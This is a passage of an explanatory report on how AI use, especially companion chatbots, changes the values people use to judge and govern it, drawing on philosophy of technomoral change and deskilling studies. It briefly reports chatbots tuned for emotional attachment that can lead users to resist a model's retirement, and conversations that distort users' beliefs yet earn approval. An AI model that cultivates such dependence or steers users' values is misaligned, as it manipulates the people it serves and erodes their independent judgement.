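# Governing AI that changes the people who govern it: the problem of shifting values

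## What is the problem of shifting values?

The problem of shifting values in the design and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is that using an AI system can change the values by which people judge it. People rely on these values to decide whether the system is safe, fair or good for them, and to set rules for it. Using the system can also change their abilities and their idea of who they are. Someone may therefore judge the same system differently before and after using it, without making an error of fact or logic either time. Some conclude that no stable standpoint remains from which to say how AI should be designed. Others look for a standard that survives the change, whether in formal models, tests of how the change came about, public procedures or goods that do not depend on anyone's opinion.

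Researchers in two fields have criticised the treatment of values as fixed. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that most approaches treat human preferences as fixed targets, although AI systems help shape them. In work on building values such as privacy into products from the start, van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Value Change and Technological Design* that designers tend to settle which values are relevant and what they mean at one point in the process, then proceed as if neither would change.

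### A year with an AI companion

Suppose a woman starts using an AI companion in January because she wants some company in the evenings. New York law describes such a product as one "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user", as quoted in The Indian Express article *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. If a pollster asked her in January, she would say that the state should restrict these products because software that imitates friendship draws people away from their friends. By December she talks to the companion every day, wants more of it and would be sorry to lose it. When the pollster calls, she opposes restrictions. Which answer should a legislator count?

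The companion had not yet influenced her January answer, and it seems wrong for a company to justify selling a product by citing approval that the product itself produced. Her December answer is better informed, since in January she was guessing about an experience she had never had. But films, newspapers and friends had already shaped her January answer, and her December knowledge can't be separated from her attachment to the companion, because she acquired both in the same conversations. Always preferring the earlier answer isn't safe either. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), systems that hold people to their past preferences could anchor a whole society to values that are slowly becoming obsolete.

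The woman is invented, but her situation is plausible. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), a survey of American adults conducted in May 2026, classed 27% of internet users as AI companion users. This broad category includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for purposes such as amusement, personal advice or company, and many of its members would not say that they have a companion. Still, 24% of them said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, and another 40% said they would miss it a bit. A majority also expected AI to deepen isolation and loneliness, so people can evidently be attached to a chatbot and still worry about chatbots.

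It is harder to tell whether using AI companions makes people want them more. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that bears on this question. It randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By the end, those with relationship-seeking versions intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future, scoring about six points higher on a 100-point scale than those with relationship-avoiding versions. Four weeks is much less than a year, though, and people who want more AI companionship may not oppose limits on it.

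The evidence for that further step is thin. In the public sample of *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), heavier users of generative AI were more opposed to discouraging or banning AI systems with subjective experience. This correlation concerns a different kind of system, and people who already liked AI may use it more.

A closer example is the protest over GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, users objected so strongly that the company temporarily restored the older model for paying customers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who saw a danger in the protest itself, because a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Some users in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) gave a different account. They had spent substantial time fitting their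 work to the model's quirks, and they presented their anger as a reasonable response to losing that labour without warning. The protest can therefore be read as evidence either that the product led its users to defend it or that only they knew what they stood to lose.

### Capacities, self-concept and desires

The companion may have changed the woman's capacities, her self-concept or her desires, and each of these matters to governing for its own reason.

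The companion user's capacities are what she can do and judge unaided, and they affect the quality of her judgement. Losing a skill does not always matter. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but is no worse off because she has GPS. They argue that the loss matters when a person needs the skill to see the world accurately, to sense what is important to her or to act on it. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, and found users who had it write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and apparently sent them almost unaltered. If the companion user does this with every difficult message, her judgement of people may decline for want of practice, and with it her judgement of whether companions are good for people. Her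 December answer would then deserve less weight even if she cared about the same things as in January. Capacities can also change for the better. Of the companion users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 73% found AI helpful for considering new ideas, by their own report.

Her self-concept, which is her idea of who she is, what she can do and what she needs, affects whose interests are at stake. In January a restriction would have protected a woman with human friends from a dubious product. By December she thinks of herself as needing that product, and the same restriction would take it away from her. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) contrasts a stable self, enclosed and with fixed interests, with a relational self that is always taking shape together with its surroundings. If selves are stable, one person with one set of interests gave both answers, and the legislator can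 ask which answer serves those interests better. If selves are relational, the companion is part of the surroundings in which she became who she is in December, and the interests that a restriction would protect may no longer be hers. There is little evidence on this point. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which people who used companions more often tended to be more attached to them, and those who were more attached tended to have both higher wellbeing and a less clear idea of who they were. The researchers questioned people only once, so they could not establish which came first.

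Desires affect the verdict directly. She wants more, so she votes against limits. But even her desires in December may conflict with each other. Kirk and colleagues measured how much participants liked the AI separately from how much they wanted it. People initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, while sadness at parting had grown. The researchers classed 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. A legislator who proposes to respect such a person's desires still has to specify which desires to respect.

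### Values, preferences and standpoints

More precisely, a value is something that a person or society holds to be important and that guides judgement across many situations, such as friendship or privacy. Value change is a change in what people hold to be important, or in how they rank or understand it. Technomoral change is a change in a society's moral norms and values to which a technology contributes. A preference is narrower than a value. It is one person's ranking of options at a given time, such as an evening with the companion over a call to a sister.

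The woman could value friendship all year and still reverse the preference. She could also keep the word "friendship" but change what she means by it, if by December she counts the companion among her friends. Nobody could tell from a record of her choices which had happened. This is a problem for AI research, which often relies on such records. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on AI value alignment, of which 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues add in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be traded off on a common scale, which a single numerical score for preferences requires.

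People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they may be changed. In January the woman might say that she does not want to become someone who would rather talk to a program than to her sister. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity up to abstract values, and place meta-preferences in the identity layer. Her meta-preference may not settle whether to go by what she wants in January or in December, because it can change too, and a year later she may be glad of what she has become. Some users even ask AI to help assess its effect on them. In the Elon University survey described above, 20% had used AI to find out whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent.

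A standpoint is the set of values and abilities with which someone judges a design. The woman's standpoint changed between January and December, and the problem of shifting values is that her use of the product caused the change.

### What people value and what is valuable

Everything above concerns what people value, which a survey can in principle discover. What is actually worth valuing is a separate question. *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption* (2024), an essay by the philosopher John Danaher in Philosophical Disquisitions, studies values in a sociological sense, as what people say they value and what their behaviour reveals. It leaves open whether changes in these values track any ideal values. Technology might push people closer to such ideals or further away. Van der Weij and colleagues also distinguish descriptions of people's values from moral values, which have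 moral reasons behind them and which many philosophers take to be independent of anyone's beliefs.

The problem depends on whether that independence is real. Suppose that human friendship is worth more than its imitation whatever anybody thinks. Then the woman's change of mind was a mistake, and the legislator faces the hard but familiar problem of finding out what is valuable when the product may have affected the judgement of the people one would ask. Now suppose instead that things are valuable only because people value them. Then the companion has changed what is good for her as well as her opinion of it, and neither her old view nor her new one is mistaken, because there is no further fact for either to get wrong. The argument that no stable standpoint remains is much stronger if this second supposition is true. A reader who rejects it can accept nearly all the evidence of value change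 and still resist the conclusion.

Sharma and colleagues take a position in between. They regard values as personal, something each person must discover for herself, but they also hold that a person can make value judgements that are inauthentic to her own values. On this view, a value judgement can be mistaken even without a standard common to everyone.

### Who does the governing

The people who govern AI include the users who choose and rate products, the designers who build them, the companies that decide what to sell, the legislators who write the rules and the voters who elect the legislators. The others may all be users too, so the legislator in the example may not be an outsider.

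Companies learn what to build partly from users' ratings, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. When a system influences the values people use to judge its later behaviour, the result may be called performative target shift. Sharma and colleagues also cite a press report that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to write speeches. In the Elon survey, 11% of companion users had used AI to explore whom or what to vote for. This evidence does not establish that AI changed a vote in parliament or at the polls, but it makes it unwise to assume that the values of those who govern have stayed the same while the public's have changed.

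The question is also a live one for lawmakers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states in a single year. New York's governor signed one on 28 October 2026; from January, as the Associated Press reported in *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), companion chatbots may not suggest to anyone under 18 that they have emotions or an actual relationship with the child. For adults the state asks much less. An earlier New York law obliges operators to remind every user, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human, and to have protocols for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. One plausible reason for the gap is that most people accept an adult's standpoint as a substitute for a child's, and no comparable substitute exists for the adult. (The substitute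 is not untouched either: 38% of Americans aged 30 to 49 who use the internet fell into the Elon survey's companion class.)

China went further with rules, in force since 15 July 2026, that forbid providers to induce emotional dependence. Several large services restricted or withdrew companions that users had created. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 89 posts and over 3,000 comments and replies on the Chinese platform RedNote, where adult users disputed the official idea of a risky relationship and asked whether the restrictions were proportionate. The sample cannot show how common such views were, but these users disagreed with regulators about whether a bond with a companion is a harm, and they did so while attached to companions themselves.

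### Why disagreement and ignorance are simpler

This problem differs from ordinary disagreement, which societies handle through votes, compromises and limits on what one person may do to another. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) mentions one such limit, John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people could use AI as they wish so long as they do not use it to harm others. These methods take people's values as given. The January woman and the December woman are unlike two citizens who disagree, because they never meet and the policy helps determine which of them will exist. She will still favour restriction if the state restricts companions, but will come to oppose it if the state permits them. Either policy can therefore end up with the approval of the people who live under it.

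Not knowing a technology's consequences is a different problem, and better information can solve it. Engineers designed wind turbines for sustainability, and studies later found that the noise could harm the health of people nearby. People already cared about health, so the finding mattered without any change in their values. But suppose the woman receives a perfect forecast in January, including that she will grow attached to the companion and be glad of it. She might still refuse, because the forecast does not settle whether her future gladness is a reason to go ahead or a reason to stay away.

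The border is less sharp than this makes it sound. Van der Weij and colleagues, the source of the turbine example, treat new information as one way that moral values change. They also describe a kind of learning that requires direct experience. People who sat near someone wearing Google Glass, spectacles with a camera, felt an intrusion on their privacy even when the device recorded nothing, which suggested that privacy has a spatial aspect. People may be able to learn some things about a technology only by living with it, and in those cases they cannot learn them without risking a change in their values.

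### Procedural fixes and structural problems

A common response is a procedural fix, which specifies how people are to choose and revise the criteria for judging AI but leaves open what the criteria should be. For AI companions, it might be a panel of users and non-users that reviews the rules every two years. This is attractive because nobody has to rank January above December at the outset. The worry is that somebody with their own standpoint must still choose the panel and its terms, and that the members keep using AI between meetings.

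If that worry cannot be met, the problem is structural, meaning that it follows from the relation between people and technology and that better design or procedure can reduce it but not remove it. A companion that flatters its users has a defect that engineers can work on. But an honest and considerate companion would also change what its users want if people form their wants by doing things. Kanwal and Tran collect research suggesting that they do, including findings that the way people are asked about their preferences helps shape their answers. On that view, even the pollster in the example would influence the answers.

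Writers use the word "structural" in different ways. Kanwal and Tran apply it to current alignment methods because, they argue, those methods neglect how preferences form. They propose a better method, so a structural limitation in their sense may be repairable. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, applies the word to the loss of human capacities and introduces the term "capacity-hostile environments" for settings in which AI impedes people from developing those capacities. This report makes a stronger claim than either when it calls the problem of shifting values structural. The claim would be false if someone could describe a way of using AI that doesn't change users' standpoints, or a standard for judging AI that holds regardless of what its users come to want.

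## How does technology change the values by which it is judged?

Philosophers of technology were studying how inventions change morality before AI companions became common. *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013), which later writers have built on and disputed, divides the effects of a technology into hard and soft impacts. A hard impact is measurable, traceable to a cause, and seen as a harm by almost everyone, as when a nuclear reactor explodes or a drug damages patients' health. Soft impacts are changes in how people relate to each other, what they aspire to and what they consider right. People can judge a hard impact by a standard they already share, but a soft impact may be a change in that standard.

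Swierstra explains how a standard can change by using a distinction between morality and ethics from the American pragmatist John Dewey. Morality, in this sense, consists mostly of routines that nobody notices. For example, people normally don't deliberate about whether to kill an irritating colleague, and something is wrong with someone who needs to. Ethics is the conscious reflection that begins when a routine stops working, for instance because people no longer follow it or because two norms conflict. A new technology can make a routine stop working. People then argue, and they may settle on a new routine or go back to the old one.

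Swierstra also describes morality as a force field in which norms and values compete. People give much the same list when asked which values are important, but they differ over how much each one matters. They may discover their own priorities only when they have to choose. A father who cares about both his daughter's happiness and his family's social standing finds out which matters more to him when he can't have both. Technology can change how strongly a norm influences people, or how many people it influences. A value can therefore lose its dominance even if no one has shown that it was mistaken.

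### Seeing differently and acting differently

Some of the mechanisms Swierstra describes work by changing what people can see. When he was young, a good host offered guests a cigarette. X-rays and computer analysis of health statistics then revealed what smoking does, and offering one became shocking. Technology can also hide consequences. People who chopped their own firewood could see what heating did to the local woods, while people with central heating rarely connect a warm room with an oil spill.

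Technology can also bring new stakeholders into view, meaning those affected by what others do. Television showed viewers hungry people in distant countries, and medical imaging let people see embryos, which might deserve moral concern. Long-range weapons do the opposite by separating the killer from the victim, although Swierstra notes that drone operators who watch a target for a long time may form an unwanted bond with him. Technology can also upset people's picture of the world and their place in it. Galileo's telescope undermined the belief that God had put humanity at the centre of creation, along with some ideas about how to live that rested on that belief.

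The other mechanisms work by changing what people can do. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Swierstra says that "can" sometimes implies "ought" as well. A man who can't swim has no duty to jump in after someone who is drowning, but he may acquire one by learning to swim. In the same way, technology gives people choices about things they once had to accept. Before doctors could test embryos, parents of a severely disabled child could only try to make sense of what had happened to them, and some concluded that it had enriched their lives. Once testing exists, declining it is also a choice, and others may ask the parents to justify it.

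Not all of these examples show values changing. Swierstra distinguishes values, which give the reasons for norms, from norms, which describe how to realise values. The host who stops offering cigarettes still cares about his guests, and the new swimmer acts on a duty to rescue that he could have accepted before he could swim. As with the noise of wind turbines, the facts or abilities are new, but the standard may not have changed. Embryo testing is a better example of a change in values. When misfortune becomes avoidable, accepting it as part of a good life becomes harder to defend, and people may come to value control more than acceptance.

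### The pill in the Netherlands

Swierstra uses the contraceptive pill to develop the idea of a force field. Before the pill, the dominant morality in the Netherlands allowed sex only between spouses and only to have children. It restricted women's sexuality more than men's, and the law did not recognise rape within marriage. In the following decades the Dutch came to accept sex before marriage, made marital rape a crime and began to see having children as something couples plan.

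The pill helped change sexual norms partly by weakening a sanction. Norms depend on sanctions as well as persuasion, and one sanction against sex outside marriage was the risk of pregnancy, with the stigma that unmarried mothers faced. Women who took the pill could ignore the norm of chastity with much less risk of either.

The pill also reversed an argument among doctors. Earlier contraceptives often failed, and most Dutch general practitioners discouraged them because they feared sharing responsibility for any abortions that followed. The pill was reliable, so doctors who wanted fewer abortions now had a reason to prescribe it, without having to change their view of abortion. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, adds that the pill was less taboo because, unlike a condom, it was not used at the moment of sex and could be taken for medical reasons. By 1976 about 40% of Dutch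 women used it, though he doubts that all of them wanted looser sexual morals.

The pill did not change everyone's morals. According to Swierstra, many Dutch citizens still chose to live by the morals of the 1950s more than forty years after its introduction. Others had favoured sexual freedom or female autonomy before the pill and had little to revise. The pill also did not always serve women's autonomy, because in a patriarchal marriage it deprived a wife of one reason to refuse sex. Values that had been marginal became more widely held, but the older morality survived as a minority view. People could still criticise the new morality from outside it, although these critics had less influence over law and custom.

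### Organ transplants and the definition of death

Organ transplantation involved a different kind of change, in the meaning of a word on which a norm depends. Surgeons may not take vital organs from a living person, but if they wait until every bodily function has stopped, the organs are useless. They began with kidneys, since a living donor has two and can spare one. For other organs they needed a donor who was, in Swierstra's phrase, "dead enough, but not yet completely dead". The rule that the donor must be dead stayed the same, but in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for brain death that allowed surgeons to take organs from bodies that would have counted as alive under the old definition.

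*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) draws on historians of medicine to show that doctors had been uncertain about death for more than a decade, and for several reasons, so surgeons' need for organs does not fully explain the moral change. From the early 1950s, mechanical ventilators kept patients' hearts beating even when recordings of electrical activity in the brain were flat. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher, who described such comatose patients in 1955, said "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII what to do, and he replied that defining death was a matter for doctors. Two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions, one that doctors could do everything possible to keep such patients alive and the other that they could withdraw artificial means.

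Henry Beecher, who chaired the Harvard committee, cared mainly about how to treat patients in an apparently irreversible coma, while some other members wanted criteria that would not obstruct transplantation. Critics have since accused the committee of giving too much weight to the need for organs. If the critics are right, transplant surgery helped to shape the definition of death by which people then judged it permissible. But even without transplants, doctors would have had to decide when to switch off a ventilator, so the need for organs can't fully explain the new definition.

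Even with the new definition, transplantation became routine only after another invention, Cyclosporin, a drug that suppresses the body's rejection of a foreign organ. As transplants succeeded more often, patients began to claim them as a right, and a shortage of organs followed. The Dutch have debated the shortage since the 1970s. Some proposals would change the technology, for instance by growing or manufacturing organs. Others would change morality, for instance by presuming consent unless a person objects, or by reserving organs for people willing to donate their own.

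### Six mechanisms

*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) offers a taxonomy of six mechanisms in three domains, whereas Swierstra argues from cases. Like Danaher's essay on values, the taxonomy covers what people believe and do and does not address what is morally true.

Two of the mechanisms affect decisions. Technology changes people's options, usually by adding some, as the ventilator did. A new option can also remove an excuse. People with only a landline couldn't be reached when they were out, but someone who doesn't answer a mobile phone may have to explain why. Technology also changes how difficult or risky it is to act on a value. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%. Technology can also make a value harder to act on. If convincing fakes make the truth harder to find online,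 people may settle for reassurance or group loyalty, or they may prize the truth more because it is scarce.

Technology affects relationships in three ways. First, it makes new relationships possible, with distant people and perhaps with machines. Danaher has argued elsewhere that relationships with robots can have the same kind of value as human ones, while Sætra thinks that love for a robot would be deficient because it would rest on control and convenience. Second, technology changes what people in a relationship expect of each other. Email led many employers to expect quick replies at all hours, and some countries restricted such demands by law in response. Third, technology shifts power. In an American study of car sales, the sociologist Stephen Barley found that salespeople bargained more honestly once customers could compare prices online and hang up the phone.

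The last mechanism is perceptual. Ultrasound images encourage expectant parents to see a foetus as a separate being and a possible patient. Working with robots may encourage people to think of humans as machines and of human irrationality as a fault to eliminate. Danaher and Sætra think that a smartphone with social media involves all six mechanisms, and that a change in one norm can spread to another. They cite an argument that contraception first weakened the taboo on sex outside marriage and then, because some people who had such sex had children anyway, weakened the stigma on birth outside marriage.

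The taxonomy is useful as a list of places to look, and it applies easily to AI companions. It is less useful for prediction, because most of the mechanisms can push a value either way and Danaher and Sætra do not rank them by importance. If a technology triggers all six, almost any later change in values will fit one of them.

### Values as tools

Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, examine how a new technology leads people to change their values. Following Dewey, they treat values as tools for evaluating situations. People carry these tools over from earlier experience and share them to some extent with their society. A technology may create what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. Their immediate reaction conflicts with the general values they bring to the situation.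 They then inquire by trying out their existing values on the new situation, reinterpreting them, acting on the result and seeing whether the trouble goes away.

Van de Poel and Kudina's simplest example involves no technology. Jane is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She believes in justice and first takes it to mean equal shares, but concludes that three slices for her and one for him would be just in this case because her need is greater. If the new interpretation applies only to this lunch, van de Poel and Kudina call it value dynamism. If many people reach similar conclusions in many situations, and "justice" comes to mean distribution by need, they call it value adaptation. Value emergence occurs when no existing value resolves the problem and people develop a new one. Their example is sustainability. The term goes back to German forestry in 1713,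 but people began to use it widely as a value for judging technology only in the late twentieth century, after pesticides and nuclear accidents had shown the harm industrial progress could do.

The categories overlap in practice. The European right to be forgotten, introduced in 2014, lets people demand the removal of some information about them from the internet. Van de Poel and Kudina class it as value adaptation, but they concede that a case can be made for either of the other labels. The idea was not wholly new, since a British law of 1974 already allowed people to leave some criminal convictions behind them.

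The accounts disagree about how much thinking value change requires. Van de Poel and Kudina argue that technology creates the conditions for value change and people's interpretation brings it about. Danaher and Sætra describe mechanisms that don't require this. If something becomes cheaper and more people do it, disapproval may fade without anybody reconsidering whether it is wrong. Nickel and colleagues, who include both van de Poel and Kudina, object to Swierstra on related grounds. They point out that moral routines can change without a controversy, that a technology can cause a controversy before anyone has used it, and that new routines can develop alongside old ones without replacing them. They use moral uncertainty, or not knowing which values apply or how, to explain why some changes are disruptive and others quiet. For example, the home pregnancy test pleased many couples in the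 late 1970s but alarmed doctors, who were no longer the ones to announce a pregnancy.

AI companions are harder to govern when they change people's values without anyone noticing a problem. The companion user from the previous section enjoyed her evenings, wanted more of them by December, and may never have felt that anything was wrong. On van de Poel and Kudina's account, such a year might never have prompted an inquiry, so her values could have changed without the reflection that might have improved them. Even an inquiry might not settle whether things had improved, because van de Poel and Kudina hold that people use values to judge whether a situation has been put right, and that these values can change during the inquiry. They answer that success depends largely on the external world and so is not simply a matter of opinion. This is convincing for pollution, which continues whatever people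 think of it, but less convincing for loneliness, where much of what needs putting right is how the person feels.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. Later they know the effects, but by then so many habits, investments and jobs depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The convenience of cars, for example, was obvious at once, but the damage to air and climate became clear only after people had arranged their towns and working lives around driving.

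Collingridge described the dilemma as one of knowledge and control, which leaves room for the hope that people will at least know how to judge a technology's effects once they see them. That hope is reasonable for cars, because a driver in 1920 would have recognised dirty air as a harm. It is less reasonable for the contraceptive pill. A Dutch official in the early 1960s who was given an accurate account of sexual behaviour in the early 1990s might well have called it a disaster, while his successor thirty years later might have read the same account and called it a liberation. By the time the effects were known, the values used to judge them had changed, partly because of the pill.

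Changing values can even make a technology's effects hard to count. Van de Poel reports that the pill had little influence on the abortion rate, despite doctors' hopes. Following the Dutch researcher Ketting, he attributes this to another change in values. People came to see pregnancy as something they could plan, and so became less willing to accept an accidental one. Better contraception prevented many unwanted pregnancies, but more of the unplanned pregnancies that still occurred were unwanted. The figures need care, because Nickel and colleagues cite the same article by Ketting but list a fall in abortions among the pill's effects. If van de Poel is right, anyone who assessed the pill by the number of unwanted pregnancies was using a category that the pill had enlarged.

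A standard response to Collingridge, which van de Poel also recommends, is to keep technologies flexible and learn in small steps. Flexible design makes it easier to correct a harm once people discover it, but it does little for people who have stopped regarding the effect as a harm, since they have no wish to correct it.

But the later standard is not necessarily worse, since van de Poel, like van der Weij and colleagues, thinks some moral knowledge may come only with experience. He also distinguishes explaining a change in values from justifying it. Someone can accept a complete account of how the pill changed sexual morality and still welcome or deplore the result. Van de Poel himself thinks the sexual revolution changed people's beliefs about what is acceptable without changing what is actually acceptable.

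### Did the technology move the values?

All of this assumes that the technology caused the change in values. Values also change because people get richer, move to cities, leave churches or campaign, and it is easy to credit an invention that arrives at the same time. Van de Poel sets three rules for a good explanation, and the account of the Dutch doctors meets all of them. The explanation should deal with a particular change, such as the change in Dutch sexual morality after the pill, because no general law governs value change. It should explain that change through the actions of individuals, because technologies and institutions influence what people do but do not act themselves. It should also show why those actions made sense to the individuals, given how they saw their situation.

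The evidence does not show that the pill was decisive in the sexual revolution. Van de Poel notes that individual values in the Netherlands had already started to shift when the pill was introduced, around 1963, although the dominant public norm had not. Condoms had existed since the Middle Ages without causing a sexual revolution. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, mention other explanations, such as rising individualism and women's growing place in the workforce, and point to an earlier sexual revolution in the 1920s. They also show that values influenced the technology. The campaigner Margaret Sanger and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick paid for research that led to the pill because they already wanted women to control their own fertility. Hopster and colleagues conclude that contraception enabled the revolution but was not its only cause,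 which is about as much as the evidence supports. In surveys they cite, the share of Americans who judged premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s. But the series starts about a decade after the pill went on sale, so it can't separate the pill's effect from a trend already under way.

Hopster and colleagues' study of duelling shows how fragile such explanations can be. They suggest that pistols helped to end duelling in Britain because pistols required less training than swords, so middle-class men could take part and the duel lost its value as a mark of gentlemanly honour. But Shoemaker, the historian whose data they rely on, rejects the idea that the middle classes brought the duel into disrepute, because the great majority of London duellists in his records were still gentlemen.

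Comparing similar regions that got a technology at different dates, for reasons unrelated to their values, would give better evidence. If attitudes shifted in each region soon after the technology arrived, wider social trends would be a poor explanation. Following the same people over time would also help. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whom van de Poel discusses, holds that people form their values before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so a society's values change mainly as generations replace each other. If he is right about a given case, a survey could record a large shift in a country where hardly any adult had changed their mind.

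Researchers would also need to measure what people value separately from what they think others value. Van de Poel cites surveys from several countries where most people privately disapprove of female genital cutting but the practice is still widespread, partly because each person assumes that the others support it. In such a society, a technology that let people discover each other's opinions could overturn a public norm without changing anyone's values. The pill may have had some of this effect in the Netherlands, if private views had already changed and its rapid spread made them visible.

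Researchers can randomly assign people to use AI, as Kirk and colleagues did with relationship-seeking chatbots. Nobody did this with the pill. Random assignment gives good evidence that the product changed the people who used it. It gives less evidence about a society's morality, because participants go home to families, employers and laws that have not changed. Many of the effects that Swierstra and the others describe depend on those changing too.

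## What has AI been shown to change in its users?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give good evidence that AI can change how well people work without it, how sure they are that they are right, and how much they want to use it again. Most of this evidence covers only the first minutes after use. Few researchers retested people a week or more after taking the AI away, and no experiment has yet shown that AI gave its users lasting new values. Such changes may be rare, or the studies may have been too short to find them.

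### Doctors who look for polyps

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

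*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Doctors then used the software on some days and worked without it on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Across 1,443 examinations, their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

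The software may not have caused the whole fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. The fall was also steepest in the two centres that started with the highest rates, which would be expected if those rates were partly due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

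In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they had the AI software. After it arrived, the same doctors found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of such software, because they compared assisted work with unaided work that exposure to AI had already made worse. This is tentative, since the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment. If it is right, a hospital that evaluated the software after installing it would overstate the benefit in the same way.

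A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the earlier study. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, with no significant change. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjusting for differences between doctors. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after AI than before it, and five did better.

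Pedersen and colleagues suggest the results differ because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish doctors may therefore have become temporarily less watchful without forgetting how to find adenomas.

The Norwegian trial can't confirm this explanation. It had no comparison group that never used AI, and on average the final phase came nearly a year or more after each doctor's first examination, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study's central estimate was a fall of 31%, though on a different measure. So a moderate lasting loss remains possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate would be surprising. *Augmentation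 or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on retained skill only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues mention another null result, a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline.

### Learning and giving up

Most AI users don't have decades of practice to fall back on, so it matters more to them whether AI affects how they learn and how long they keep trying.

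Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied companion users' wellbeing and sense of self, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports the results. One group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the other worked without AI. The researchers had given the AI the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. They then took the AI away without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem, which the researchers treated as a sign of giving up. The table shows how the groups did on these final problems. Cohen's d expresses the difference in solving in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

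| Task | People analysed | Solved: AI group / control | Cohen's d | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

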